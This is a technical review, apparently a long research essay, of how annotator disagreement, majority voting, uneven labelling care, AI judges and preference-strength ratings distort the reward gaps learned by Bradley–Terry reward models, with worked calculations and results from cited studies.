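| 0.5 | 68% | 16% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 13% | 12.5% | 31% |

The top row describes two equally good responses, and the bottom row describes a pair that people disagree about. Training fits these probabilities to the spread of annotators' labels.

The area under the ROC curve measures how well a model finds divided pairs. It is the chance that the model ranks a divided pair as more divisive than an agreed one, so guessing scores 0.5. When small reward gaps were taken as the sign of disagreement, the Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels scored 0.458 on MultiPref and 0.482 on HelpSteer2. The new model scored 0.615 and 0.582, and predicted individual choices just as accurately. A model that predicted the probability of each of the five HelpSteer2 scores reached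 0.648 but was about two points less accurate.

This is progress, but a score of 0.615 still means the new model gets the order wrong nearly four times in ten. It also learned from ties and from the strength of preferences, which the Bradley–Terry models were not trained on. An earlier mean-and-variance method that did not use this information scored only 0.549 on MultiPref, and its accuracy was 13 points lower. Richer labels may therefore account for much of the improvement. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) takes the same approach, training on the share of votes each response received in MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and two other datasets.

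AI judges' verdicts also fail to reflect disagreement among annotators. In Zhang and colleagues' test, a judge picked a winner on 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs where annotators diverged and 73.1% of those where they agreed. Bakshi, Wang and Shahid (2026), in *Evaluating Human-LLM Alignment on Visualization Preference*, asked ten people and five AI models to compare 24 pairs of charts. Four of the models, including GPT-5 Chat and Claude Opus 4.5, varied less over repeated runs than the people did among themselves on 21 to 24 of the pairs. A predictor that matched the human votes would have varied less on about 11. The models weren't asked to estimate the disagreement, so these results don't show that they couldn't. But a team that uses one judge's verdicts as labels will get near-unanimous labels on pairs that divide people.

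### When the people set the limit on accuracy

Meta published an early breakdown of reward-model accuracy for Llama 2 in 2023. It tested two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, on new human choices of the kind each had trained on:

| Annotator's rating of the preferred response | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
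| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

An accuracy of 54.7% looks like failure, but the people limit how high it can go. If 55% of them prefer A, a perfect reward model always picks A and matches a randomly chosen annotator 55% of the time. Two annotators would agree with each other even less often:

0.55² + 0.45² = 50.5%

A reward model can agree with people more often than they agree with one another, even if it is no better than they are at judging responses. As expected, Meta's annotators agreed less on similar responses than on distinct ones. With only one vote per pair, however, we can't tell how much of the reward model's measured error comes from the model and how much from disagreement among annotators.

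How firmly annotators' disagreement limits a model's accuracy depends on why they disagree. If the responses are equally good, no model can exceed the limit. If annotators have opposing preferences, a model could exceed it if it had information about who was asking, but not if it gave each response a single score for everybody. If annotators were careless, better labels would raise the limit. Zhu and colleagues estimated the limit for their design comparisons at 74.1%, and a small model trained on the data reached 61.1%, so there was still room for improvement.

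### Asking the same person twice

Asking people the same question twice is the most direct way to separate firm preferences from indifference and carelessness. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared chatbot responses to their own past questions, then judged 75 of the pairs again three days later. They chose the same side on 34 of the 46 pairs where they had first rated one response "much better" (74%), and on 17 of the 29 where they had rated it "slightly better" (59%). The difference is in the expected direction but has a standard error of about 11 points. It is more striking that people failed to repeat about a quarter of their strong preferences. The researchers used only the "much better" pairs to train and test their reward model.

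Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many labels don't record a preference. They looked for people who contradicted themselves in two datasets with 100-point ratings, PRISM (ratings of chatbot responses) and PluriHarms (ratings of how harmful a request was). Each rating is of a single item, so the PluriHarms results concern an acceptability threshold, not the decision boundary between two responses.

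Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM where one person had given the identical response scores at least 15 points apart. One annotator rated a routine greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 cases had no preference behind them, 14 reflected a view made up on the spot, 4 came from confusion about the task and 1 from a real but unsettled opinion. They examined only contradictions, so these proportions can't be generalized to all ratings. In PluriHarms, they compared ratings of requests that meant the same but used different words, and the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of comparisons.

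One study of PluriHarms ratings tested how inconsistent raters affect majority verdicts. It scored each rater's inconsistency by dividing the variance of their ratings within one theme, such as self-harm, by the variance of random sets of their ratings. It then split the raters at the median score, repeatedly drew panels of five, and counted a request as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. The study reports that removing the inconsistent raters flipped the verdict on 18.6% of requests and moved the average rating by 13.2 points.

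The headline percentage and the 13.2-point figure both appear too high. In the appendix, the verdict flipped on 17 of the 150 requests (11%) when only consistent raters were counted, and on 11 when only inconsistent raters were counted. The headline percentage matches the sum of the two, but only the first count measures the effect of removing inconsistent raters. The 13.2 points are the difference between the two halves of the raters, so dropping one half would move the overall average by only about half as much.

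Two features of *PluriHarms* are further reasons for caution. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) deliberately filled it with requests of intermediate harmfulness, where verdicts flip easily. They also wrote milder and more severe versions of similar requests, so a careful rater should give varied scores within a theme. Someone who rates every request about self-harm at 95 would look more consistent than someone who scores a safety question differently from a request for instructions. That could help explain why the "consistent" raters gave higher harm ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent raters would produce better reward models.

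### Disagreement as noise or as information

People who treat disagreement as noise can cite how often annotators contradict themselves and the results of removing disagreement from the data. *RLTHF* (2025), which presents a method for directing human labels to hard pairs, trained a reward model on two public datasets and reversed every label that conflicted with the model's ranking. This changed 25% of the labels in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and 20% in a set of summaries. Policies trained on the reversed labels improved more than those trained on the originals. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that the share of wrong labels in common datasets ranges from very small to nearly half.

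Methods that reverse unexpected labels can't separate mistakes from minority opinions, because a model can assign a low probability to both. If 75% of people prefer A and 25% sincerely prefer B, reversing the unexpected labels turns a moderate preference into a unanimous one. The policy may still improve, since the average user does prefer A, but the labels no longer show how large the reward gap between A and B should be. *RLTHF* also used the reversed labels as the correct answers in its experiments, which favours anything that agrees with the first reward model.

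Disagreement often has a pattern, which is the case for treating it as information. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites work tracing it to ambiguous language, different interpretations and different values. Li and colleagues found that education, political views and experience of online abuse helped predict how harmful people thought a request was, and that models adapted to the individual predicted that person's ratings better. However, personal traits and their interactions explained only about 7% of the variance in ratings, while features of the requests explained 27%. Most of the disagreement between people therefore remains unexplained, and the same ratings can support either side of the debate.

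When two annotators disagree and each repeats their choice later, they may be reading the instructions differently rather than holding different values. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may read as "informative" and another as "emotionally supportive". Clearer instructions might remove that disagreement, but they wouldn't remove one caused by a real difference in values.

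*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) combines the two views by filtering out logically inconsistent labels and modelling the remaining disagreement. But its example of legitimate disagreement is two people who agree on which response is better and differ only on how bad the other one is, which leaves out the harder case where people want opposite things.

The two views call for opposite treatments of the same split vote, so a team needs evidence about its own data. Published datasets often can't supply that evidence because, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out, they don't reliably record which person gave which label, so nobody can check whether an annotator repeated a choice.

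This evidence costs little to collect. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing annotators 5–8% of their items a second time, with at least 20 others in between. On a job of 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, 500 repeats would add $250 to a $5,000 bill and measure overall consistency to within about two points. The team could then send a sample of the inconsistent pairs to careful annotators. If these annotators agree on a winner, the original labels were careless and the remaining borderline pairs deserve more effort. If they still can't choose, the team can accept a gap near zero and spend the money elsewhere. Where annotators consistently prefer different responses, someone has to decide whose preference the policy should follow, or whether it should ask the user.

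## Careful labels on borderline pairs and quick labels on the rest

Teams often ask several people to label each borderline pair but collect only one quick label for each clear pair. The reward model can then learn the wrong reward gaps, even if every label is reasonable. The extra care changes how often the better response is labeled as preferred, but only for borderline pairs, so the two kinds of pair no longer share a link function between reward gap and label probability.

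### Five votes reduced to one label

Suppose 60% of people prefer response A to response B, a true gap of 0.41, and 90% prefer C to D, a true gap of 2.20. The team collects five votes on the first pair and keeps only the majority label. A wins that label if at least three of the five annotators choose it, which has probability

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 68.3%

A reward model that pools many such borderline pairs learns a reward gap of log(0.683/0.317) = 0.77. The clear pair gets one vote, so its gap stays at 2.20. The ratio of the clear gap to the borderline gap therefore falls from 5.4 to 2.9.

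The majority label is sound as a verdict, since it picks the more popular response more often than a single vote would. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses win rates to measure the gap between two responses, and taking a majority raises the more popular response's win rate without changing anyone's preference.

The distortion can even put responses in the wrong order. Suppose three stylistic improvements each win 60% of votes, a factual correction wins 90%, and their effects on the score add up. A response with only the correction should score 2.20 − 1.22 = 0.98 higher than one with only the three stylistic improvements. If the team used majority labels for the stylistic pairs and single labels for the corrections, the stylistic improvements would add up to 2.30, and the uncorrected response would score higher.

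Adjusting β can't fix the error because it is uneven. Raising β from 0.2 to 0.38 would restore the right odds for A and B, but training would then multiply the odds of C over D by about 340 instead of about 59,000.

Taking five votes on every pair would do less damage:

| Votes behind each label | 55% prefer the better response | 60% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 1.10 | 2.20 |
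| 3 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 1.69 | 3.55 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.77 | 2.16 | 4.75 |

With five votes on every pair, all four gaps roughly double, and a larger β compensates for most of the change. Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022) prove a general result of this kind in *How many labelers do you have?* for a linear model with m independent votes on every example. They assume that the features have a convenient distribution, such as a normal one. Training on majority labels then finds the right relative weights for the features but inflates all of them by a factor that grows like √m. The theorem requires the same m for every example, so it doesn't apply when a team uses five votes for close pairs and one for the rest.

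The reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained on MultiPref show the inflation in practice. On pairs where annotators agreed, the average predictions correspond to a gap of about 1.30 after training on majority labels and 0.70 after training on all the votes. The difference was smaller on HelpSteer2, about 1.10 against 0.94.

### Keeping every vote

The remedy is to train the reward model on all five votes as separate labels. If a pair gets three votes for A and two for B, the loss includes three labels for A and two for B. Over many similar pairs, A gets 60% of the votes, so the loss is lowest at the true reward gap of 0.41. The extra votes then make the estimate more precise without biasing it. With 1,000 similar pairs, the standard error of the gap is 0.065 with one vote per pair and 0.029 with five.

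Each vote should normally have a weight of 1, so that a pair with five votes counts five times as much as a pair with one. If the Bradley–Terry formula holds and the annotators vote independently, this weighting makes the best use of the data. It also remains safe when the number of votes depends on how the first few turned out. Suppose a team asks two people about each pair and a third only if they disagree. On pairs that 60% of people would decide for A, the three ways of using the votes give different results:

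| What the team keeps | Share for A | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|
| Every vote, each with weight 1 | 60.0% | 0.41 |
| The share of votes for A, each pair with weight 1 | 61.6% | 0.47 |
| The majority label | 64.8% | 0.61 |

Giving each pair equal weight introduces a bias here because it underweights the split pairs, which contain more votes for B than average.

If no single set of scores fits all the preferences, the fitted scores are a compromise, and collecting five votes on each borderline pair pulls them towards those pairs. A team that wants the compromise to reflect its original mix of pairs can weight every pair equally by giving each of the five votes a weight of one-fifth, provided it fixed the number of votes before seeing any of them.

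*Judging with Confidence* (2025) does something similar when it trains an AI judge to predict preference probabilities. If a pair has several votes, it uses the vote share as the training target. With only one vote, it uses a scoring rule that gives the best average score when the judge reports the true probability. Both methods aim at the same probability, but the vote share is a less noisy target. The votes came from another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the judge learned that model's preferences.

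Whether to buy five votes on one pair at all is another matter. In Cheng and colleagues' theory, with every vote kept, the variance of the estimated feature weights is proportional to

(misfit + noise / m) / n

where n is the number of examples, m is the number of votes on each and "misfit" measures how far the assumed link function is from the real one. For a fixed total of n × m votes, this is lowest when m = 1. If the link function is correct, five votes on one pair are worth the same as one vote on each of five similar pairs, and if it is wrong they are worth less. Repeated votes are still useful for finding out why people disagree.

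Teams that have thrown away the individual votes can still recover some of the information. If they know that each majority label came from five annotators, they can replace the logistic curve for those pairs with the probability of winning a five-person majority, and the fit will again estimate the true gap. The loss of precision depends on the pair. A majority label from five annotators preserves about 66% of the information in their votes at a 60–40 split, but only about 13% at 90–10, where nearly every majority label is the same.

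### What dataset builders do with split votes

Published datasets rarely use a plain majority. *HelpSteer2* (2024) kept only the three ratings of each response that agreed most. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar rule to direct comparisons of the same responses. Three to five annotators rated each pair from −3 to 3, with no option for a tie. The team averaged the three most similar ratings and rounded to the nearest whole number. It dropped the pairs whose three ratings differed by more than two points, about 10% of the total, and the 22% of pairs that rounded to zero.

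The effect of this rule depends on how many people rated the pair. Suppose 60% of annotators find A slightly better (a rating of 1 in its favour) and the rest find B slightly better. With three annotators, a two-to-one vote averages a third of a point and rounds to zero, so the rule keeps only unanimous pairs. With five annotators, at least three always agree, and the rule discards the others as outliers.

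| Annotators | Pairs that survive | Share won by A | Learned gap (true gap 0.41) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28% | 77.1% | 1.22 |
| 4 | 65% | 72.6% | 0.98 |
| 5 | 100% | 68.3% | 0.77 |

Keeping only unanimous pairs multiplies the gap by the number of voters. With three voters, for example, log(p³/(1 − p)³) is three times log(p/(1 − p)). Asking more people makes the distortion smaller here, but larger with plain majority labels.

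The cleaning in *HelpSteer2-Preference* raised agreement between annotators from 0.49 to 0.88 on a standard measure where 1 is perfect. The team took this as a sign of reliable data, but deleting disagreement would raise measured agreement even if annotators had rated at random. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used the same procedure on more than 40,000 pairs and again excluded those that rounded to zero from reward model training.

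With an even number of votes, the tie-breaking rule matters too. If two annotators vote and a coin settles disagreements, A wins with probability p² + p(1 − p) = p, so the second vote doesn't change A's chance of winning. If disagreements always go to B, A wins with probability p², so a response that 60% of people prefer wins only 36% of the time. *Whose Gold?* (2026) points out that the two expert annotators in MultiPref disagreed on 50.1% of pairs. The tie-breaking rule would therefore decide the experts' "majority" label for about half the dataset.

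Some datasets mix heavily filtered labels with raw ones. *HPSv3* (2025) presents a reward model for images. Its builders had 9 to 19 annotators judge each pair and kept the pairs with a confidence above 95%. They then added preference labels collected directly from Discord for images made with Midjourney. If "confidence" means the share of annotators who agree, every pair they kept after filtering was unanimous, because even 18 out of 19 is below 95%. A unanimous vote of nine multiplies the gap by nine. Most of the unanimous pairs will be clear ones, so this careful labeling would widen the clear gaps instead of the borderline ones.

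### Three small steps and one large one

In the first example, the borderline pair and the clear pair shared no responses, so a reward model could match both label frequencies exactly. It can't do this when the comparisons form a chain. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats D, each with 60% of votes. The true gap between A and D is 3 × 0.41 = 1.22, so 77.1% of people prefer A to D.

The team treats the three neighbouring pairs as borderline and takes the majority of five votes on each. It treats A against D as clear and takes one vote. The majority labels imply three gaps of 0.77, which add up to 2.30, while the direct label implies 1.22. Since each response has only one score, training has to compromise:

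| Share of labels that compare A with D | Learned gap from A to D (true gap 1.22) | Predicted share preferring A |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.30 | 90.9% |
| 10% | 1.87 | 86.6% |
| 25% | 1.56 | 82.7% |
| 50% | 1.36 | 79.5% |
| 100% | 1.22 | 77.1% |

At 25%, for instance, the reward model predicts that 62.7% of people will prefer A to B, which is between the true 60% and the 68.3% in the labels. More data of the same kind would make this estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 60%.

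The true preferences in this example fit the Bradley–Terry formula perfectly, so the misspecification comes entirely from how the team processed its votes. If the team had kept all the votes, the steps would have added up to 1.22 and matched the direct comparison, whatever share of the labels each had.

### Haste on clear pairs

Keeping every vote doesn't help if the annotators rush through the clear pairs. Suppose 95% of attentive people prefer C to D, a gap of 2.94, but one label in ten is a random click. C then wins

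0.05 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 90.5%

of the labels, and the learned gap falls to 2.25. Together with a majority label on the 60% pair, this reduces the ratio between the clear gap and the borderline gap from 7.3 to 2.9.

Random clicks do much more harm to large gaps than to small ones:

| Lapse rate | True gap 0.41 | True gap 2.94 | True gap 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.40 | 2.77 | 4.38 |
| 5% | 0.38 | 2.55 | 3.57 |
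| 10% | 0.36 | 2.25 | 2.90 |
| 20% | 0.32 | 1.81 | 2.18 |

A 10% lapse rate shrinks the smallest gap by about a tenth and the largest by more than half. A gap of 6 depends on two or three dissenting votes in a thousand, and even a 2% lapse rate adds about ten more. A team that has to accept some carelessness would therefore damage its gaps least by accepting it on the borderline pairs. The usual practice is the opposite, which seems natural because clear pairs are easy to judge.

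Hurried annotators may also read less closely without ever clicking at random. One way to represent this is to divide the gap by a noise level, so that

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(gap / noise)

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this formula to simulate noisier annotators. Doubling the noise halves every gap, so annotators who would label a pair correctly 90% of the time do so only 75% of the time. In a simple simulated environment, the method under test handled a 10% increase in noise but did worse when the noise doubled. If careful annotators with a noise level of 1 label the borderline pairs, and hurried ones with a noise level of 2 label the clear pairs, our borderline gap stays at 0.41 and our clear gap falls from 2.20 to 1.10.

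The labels alone aren't enough to detect this error. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) shows that when noise varies between prompts, choices between two responses determine only the ratio of gap to noise, because doubling both for a prompt leaves every probability unchanged. The same is true of two groups of annotators who never label the same pairs. A learned gap of 1.10 on a clear pair could come from a large gap with hurried labels or a moderate gap with careful ones.

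Teams can solve this by giving both groups some of the same pairs. If the relative sizes of the gaps are already known, about 230 careful labels on pairs with a true gap of 2.4 are enough to estimate the careful group's scale to within 10%. The hurried group, with twice the noise, needs about 390. The team can then give each group its own noise level in the formula. It can also use the shared pairs to estimate how often each group clicks at random (its lapse rate), though small errors in this estimate matter at large gaps. If the true lapse rate is 10% and the team estimates 5%, the corrected gap for the 95% pair would be 2.53 instead of 2.94.

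### When people and AI judges share the work

If an AI judge always returns the same verdict on a pair, that verdict acts much like a majority label from a large panel. Suppose a judge picks the more popular response in 90% of a group of pairs on which people split 60 to 40. A reward model trained on its verdicts learns a reward gap of 2.20 for the group, the same as for a pair that 90% of people agree on. If people label the clear pairs and the judge labels the close ones, the learned gaps no longer distinguish small differences in preference from large ones.

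*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model that needs little compute and a judge that needs more, DeepSeek-R1, while the policy is training. The reward model reads both responses together and predicts the gap between them directly. It also produces an uncertainty score based on how far the pair lies from its training data, and pairs that score above a threshold go to the judge. The researchers deliberately avoided sending pairs to the judge just because they were close, reasoning that a better judge can't remove real disagreement among people.

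They compared this rule with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs to the judge. On RewardBench, the reward model alone was right 87.3% of the time and the judge alone 92.3%. With 42.5% of pairs sent to the judge, accuracy was 91.6% under the uncertainty rule and 89.1% under random routing. The advantage was larger on RM-Bench, a benchmark with misleading differences in style. With 44% of pairs sent to the judge, accuracy there was 81.9% under the uncertainty rule and 77.1% under random routing. The judge took longer on uncertain pairs, but the rule was also more accurate for the same amount of time. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, policies trained with the rule scored 1.2 to 2.4 points higher than those trained with random routing, and each score had a margin of error of about two points.

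The two sources of reward used different scales. During policy training, the researchers converted the judge's verdicts to gaps of −2, 0 or 2, so every win counted as an 88% preference, however narrow. If the judge ranks all four responses to a prompt without a tie, averaging these gaps gives the responses rewards of 2, 0.67, −0.67 and −2, whatever their true quality. A pair just below the uncertainty threshold might have a gap of 0.3, while a nearly identical pair just above it would have a gap of 2. The benchmarks measure only whether the correct response wins, so the accuracy results don't show whether this difference in scale matters.

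*CoAct* bases its quick labels on how consistently the policy answers a question. The policy answers each question eight times, and *CoAct* labels a response with the most common final answer the winner and one with the least common answer the loser. It sends the least consistent cases to an expensive labeller, along with consistent cases that look unlike questions the policy has already got right. The expensive labeller was GPT-5 with access to the correct answers, which stood in for a human expert and judged 300 pairs per round.

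After four rounds of *CoAct*, a model based on Llama 3 8B scored 43.6% on school mathematics problems, compared with 39.4% for the best rival method. Without the quick labels and the extra questions that *CoAct* generates, the model scored 36.4%. More than 80% of the consistent cases that the second check picked out had the wrong winner.

*CoAct* trains on both kinds of label with the same loss and weight. Its theoretical argument for mixing them assumes that the careful labels are perfect and the quick ones are wrong at a constant rate below one half. With a 10% error rate, each quick label is worth 0.64 of a careful one. But the same errors would limit the gap learned from quick labels to 2.20, while the gap learned from perfect labels has no limit. This limit probably does little harm in mathematics, where the policy mainly has to learn which answer is right. It would be a more serious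 problem for advice in which some mistakes are much worse than others.

Of the three methods, only the one by Du and colleagues uses a common scale. Its bias term links the two kinds of label:

judge's log-odds = human gap + judge's bias

If people prefer a longer answer by 0.41 and the judge's bias toward length adds 0.50, the judge will choose that answer 71% of the time. The method subtracts the 0.50 to keep it out of the reward. It also uses the judge's stated probabilities, splitting the probability of a tie equally between the two answers, so it doesn't count a narrow preference as a full win. Choosing pairs with a rule that accounted for the bias reduced the average loss from the resulting policy by 29% compared with a similar rule that ignored it. Both rules used the same joint estimate of the preference gap and the bias, so the 29% measures the benefit of better selection, not of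 the common scale.

Each experiment used between 32 and 512 new human labels, but setting up the common scale also required 8,575 earlier comparisons with both human and AI labels, from which the researchers learned the form of each judge's bias. The bias term is also limited to two learned features per judge. If a judge shared people's preferences but was twice as decisive, its bias would have to equal the human gap, and those two features may not be able to represent that.

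### The case for care where errors are likeliest

Annotators are most likely to choose the less popular response when the two are close. Sun and colleagues simulated annotators who behave this way, citing psychological research on the limits of human judgement. The probability of a correct label was the logistic function of the gap between the two responses' scores, so at a gap of 0.41 four labels in ten were wrong. If the aim is a dataset with as few wrong labels as possible, the obvious pairs to label a second time are the close ones, because their first labels are the least reliable.

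But this simulation is equivalent to the Bradley–Terry model. The labels it treats as errors are the minority labels from which a reward model learns how much better one response is than the other. If the team corrected them all, the reward model would learn which response is better but have no evidence that the two were close.

Extra votes also prevent few errors near the decision boundary. Going from one vote to a majority of five cuts the share of wrong labels from 40% to 31.7% on a pair where 60% of people agree, and from 10% to 0.9% where 90% agree, so it prevents slightly more errors on the clearer pair. The reduction is largest, at nearly 15 percentage points, when about 76% of people agree. Extra votes don't help on an exact tie because there is no right answer.

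The argument for extra care is much stronger when a pair is hard to judge but one response is far better. An expert who checks every line of the two long proofs would almost always choose the valid one, which won only 60% of the careless votes. Expert labels would produce a larger gap, which is correct because the team wants the preference people would have if they understood the proofs. More votes from annotators who can't follow the proofs would be a poor substitute for one expert.

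There is also good evidence that careful checking improves reward models overall. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, spending between ten seconds and five minutes on each, and an automatic process curated tens of millions more. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the initial data brought almost no improvement, but an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on 290,000 pairs from the curated mixture beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. These results show that checking labels helps, but not that the checking should be concentrated on close pairs.

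Majority labels also have a statistical defence. Cheng and colleagues found that when annotators don't follow the assumed link function, extra votes stop improving the relative feature weights if the model trains on every vote, but keep improving them slowly if it trains on majority labels. Majority labels lose little precision when most examples are close to ties. A team that needs only the order of responses could reasonably prefer majority labels, as long as it uses the same number of votes on every pair. But in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, on two real datasets and one partly synthetic one, training on every vote gave better-calibrated predictions and fewer classification errors.

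### No direct test at a fixed budget

As of December 2026, no one seems to have published an experiment that fixes the labelling budget and varies the care per pair according to the gap between the two responses. The routing experiment by Xu, Lu and colleagues comes closest, since it compares two ways of using the same number of judge calls, but it routes pairs by their distance from the training data and measures only accuracy and policy quality. For now, the distortion that uneven care causes in real reward models can therefore only be estimated by calculation, and its size will depend on how much a large network pools information across close and clear pairs.

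A direct test would train three reward models on the same pool of pairs with the same total number of votes. The first would use majority labels on close pairs and single labels on clear ones, the second would use the same votes but keep them all, and the third would spread the votes evenly across pairs. Researchers would then compare each model's learned gaps with fresh votes on pairs with gaps of every size. Comparing the first two models would show how discarding votes affects the learned gaps, and comparing the second and third would show whether concentrating votes on close pairs was worthwhile.

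Researchers could run a small version on MultiPref without new labelling, because it keeps all four votes on each pair and, as *ResponseRank* (2025) describes, records how long each annotator took. The distortion would be milder than in the five-vote example, because a majority of four with random tie-breaking is equivalent to a majority of three and turns a gap of 0.41 into 0.61. Researchers could also use the recorded times to check whether fast votes on clear pairs go against the other three annotators more often than slow votes.

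## Recording how strong a preference is

When one response is much better than the other, almost every vote goes to it, so even a team that labels carefully and keeps every vote learns little about the size of the gap. To measure large gaps, the team has to record more than "A is better", for example how much better A is, how severe B's fault is, how long the annotator took or how many annotators agreed.

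### What a bare choice leaves out

A label for the better response is only 1.6% more likely at a gap of 6 than at a gap of 4. A team that gave the two gaps even odds at first would need 191 such labels in a row to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of 6, and one contrary label would cancel about 127 of them.

Many groups of clear pairs have no contrary labels. With 100 labels, the chance of this is 16% at a true gap of 4 and 78% at a true gap of 6. The learned gap then keeps growing until the training procedure stops it. If gradient descent adjusts a single gap from zero with a step size of 1, the gap reaches about 4.6 after 100 steps, 6.9 after 1,000 and 9.2 after 10,000. Regularisation stops the growth, but at an arbitrary point. If developers add a penalty of (λ/2) · gap² to the average loss, the gap settles at 3.4 when λ is 0.01 and at 5.2 when λ is 0.001. None of these learned gaps depends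 on how much better people think the response is.

An experiment in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) probably shows this happening. They trained a model based on Gemma 2 2B on 32,768 pairs, none labelled as ties, and tested it against the preference probabilities of a larger reward model. It picked the right winner 93.6% of the time, but its average log loss was 6.48, compared with 0.69 for a model that rates every pair a tie. Since it picked so few wrong winners, only enormous gaps between its scores for the two responses can explain a loss that high. When a quarter of the training pairs were ties, the loss fell to 0.60 and accuracy rose slightly.

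### Mild and severe harm

Labels at the acceptability threshold lose the same kind of information. A mild insult and a working recipe for poison both count as "unsafe", so a model trained only on that label has no direct evidence that the recipe is far worse.

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) provides severity levels for 265,000 question-and-answer pairs, which people and AI models labelled together. Minor harm affects individuals briefly, and they recover without outside help. Moderate harm usually breaks the law and calls for professional or government intervention. Severe harm is widespread and lasting, and responding to it takes national or international resources. A classifier trained on these levels separated safe from unsafe answers with 93% accuracy and chose the right level with 85% accuracy. However, it gave the correct level to only 64% of the severe answers and may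 have marked many of the others as moderate.

A model may not need these levels to learn severity. Ji and colleagues also trained a model to score harmfulness from safe/unsafe labels and people's choices of the more harmful answer. Its average scores followed the safety grades people gave other answers, and its zero point fell near the boundary between the safe and unsafe grades. This makes sense, because comparing two unsafe answers shows which is worse, and the safe/unsafe labels set the zero point. But safety grades are only ordered categories, so the match doesn't show that the model scored the distance between a moderate and a severe answer correctly.

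In *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) added severity information without asking people for it. A language model listed the kinds of violation within each harm category, ranked them by severity and wrote policies of increasing strictness. The most lenient policy banned only the worst violations. The researchers kept two policies as a pair if a classifier showed, with 95% confidence, that the stricter one caught more than 95% of what the more lenient one caught. They then trained a reward model to give the same response a safety score that was higher, by a margin, under the more lenient policy.

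Adding these pairs raised accuracy from 66.1% to 76.6% on safety comparisons from Safe RLHF, an existing dataset. It also reduced calibration error on all three datasets where the researchers measured it, for example from 0.141 to 0.123 on one set of unfamiliar policies. However, language models produced the severity ranking, so the reward model learned which harms those models ranked as worse.

Severity levels are also useful for testing a policy. In OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a reasoning model graded unsafe responses on a four-level scale that combined the harm's severity and likelihood. Policies trained to give as much safe help as possible, instead of simply refusing, tended to produce less severe content when they failed, a difference that a failure rate alone would not show.

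### Ratings and the margin loss

The best-known way to train on preference strength is the margin loss that Meta used for Llama 2. Annotators rated how much better their chosen response was, and Meta subtracted a margin m, which depended on the rating, from the learned gap:

loss = log(1 + e^(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)))

With a margin of 3, a gap of 5 has the same loss as a gap of 2 would have without one, so training pushes clear pairs further apart. Meta tried two sets of margins and measured accuracy on held-out helpfulness choices:

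| Margins, from the strongest rating to the weakest | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better, or unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The large margins improved accuracy by 1.6 points on the clearest pairs and made little difference elsewhere. But these figures don't show whether the gaps themselves improved. Meta also found that the margins pushed scores towards two extremes, and warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to this.

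With a margin in the loss, the reward gap no longer matches the share of people who prefer each response. Suppose 90% of people prefer A, and everyone on both sides rates their own choice "significantly better". The ordinary loss gives a gap of 2.2, which corresponds to the 90% preference, while a margin of 3 gives a gap of 5.1, which corresponds to 99.4%. A margin also doesn't stop the gap from growing without limit when nobody chooses B. The loss still falls as the gap grows, and after the same amount of training the gap is about 3 larger than without the margin. The spacing between categories then comes mainly from the numbers the developers chose.

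Meta removed the margin for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the reason as "diminishing improvements after data scaling". If "improvements" means accuracy, this is expected, because a reward model with enough data can usually order clear pairs correctly from choices alone. Strength ratings could still be useful for measuring the gap between two responses. Meta kept collecting them, but only to filter out close pairs. According to Lambert, no method of using preference strength has become standard.

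Llama 3's annotators also improved some of the chosen responses by editing them. If the edited response is better than the chosen one, and the chosen one is better than the rejected one, the gap between the edited and rejected responses must be larger than the gap between either of them and the chosen response. Editing therefore gives some information about preference strength without a rating.

Other researchers have used margins without asking people to rate the strength of their preferences. Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, had GPT-4 rate the strength of preferences in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Training with margins based on these ratings raised accuracy on the test set from 60.8% to 61.7%. They also proposed a method without ratings, which uses the average learned gap in each training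 batch as the margin for every pair below that average. This method pushes the scores of near ties apart even when people find the responses equally good.

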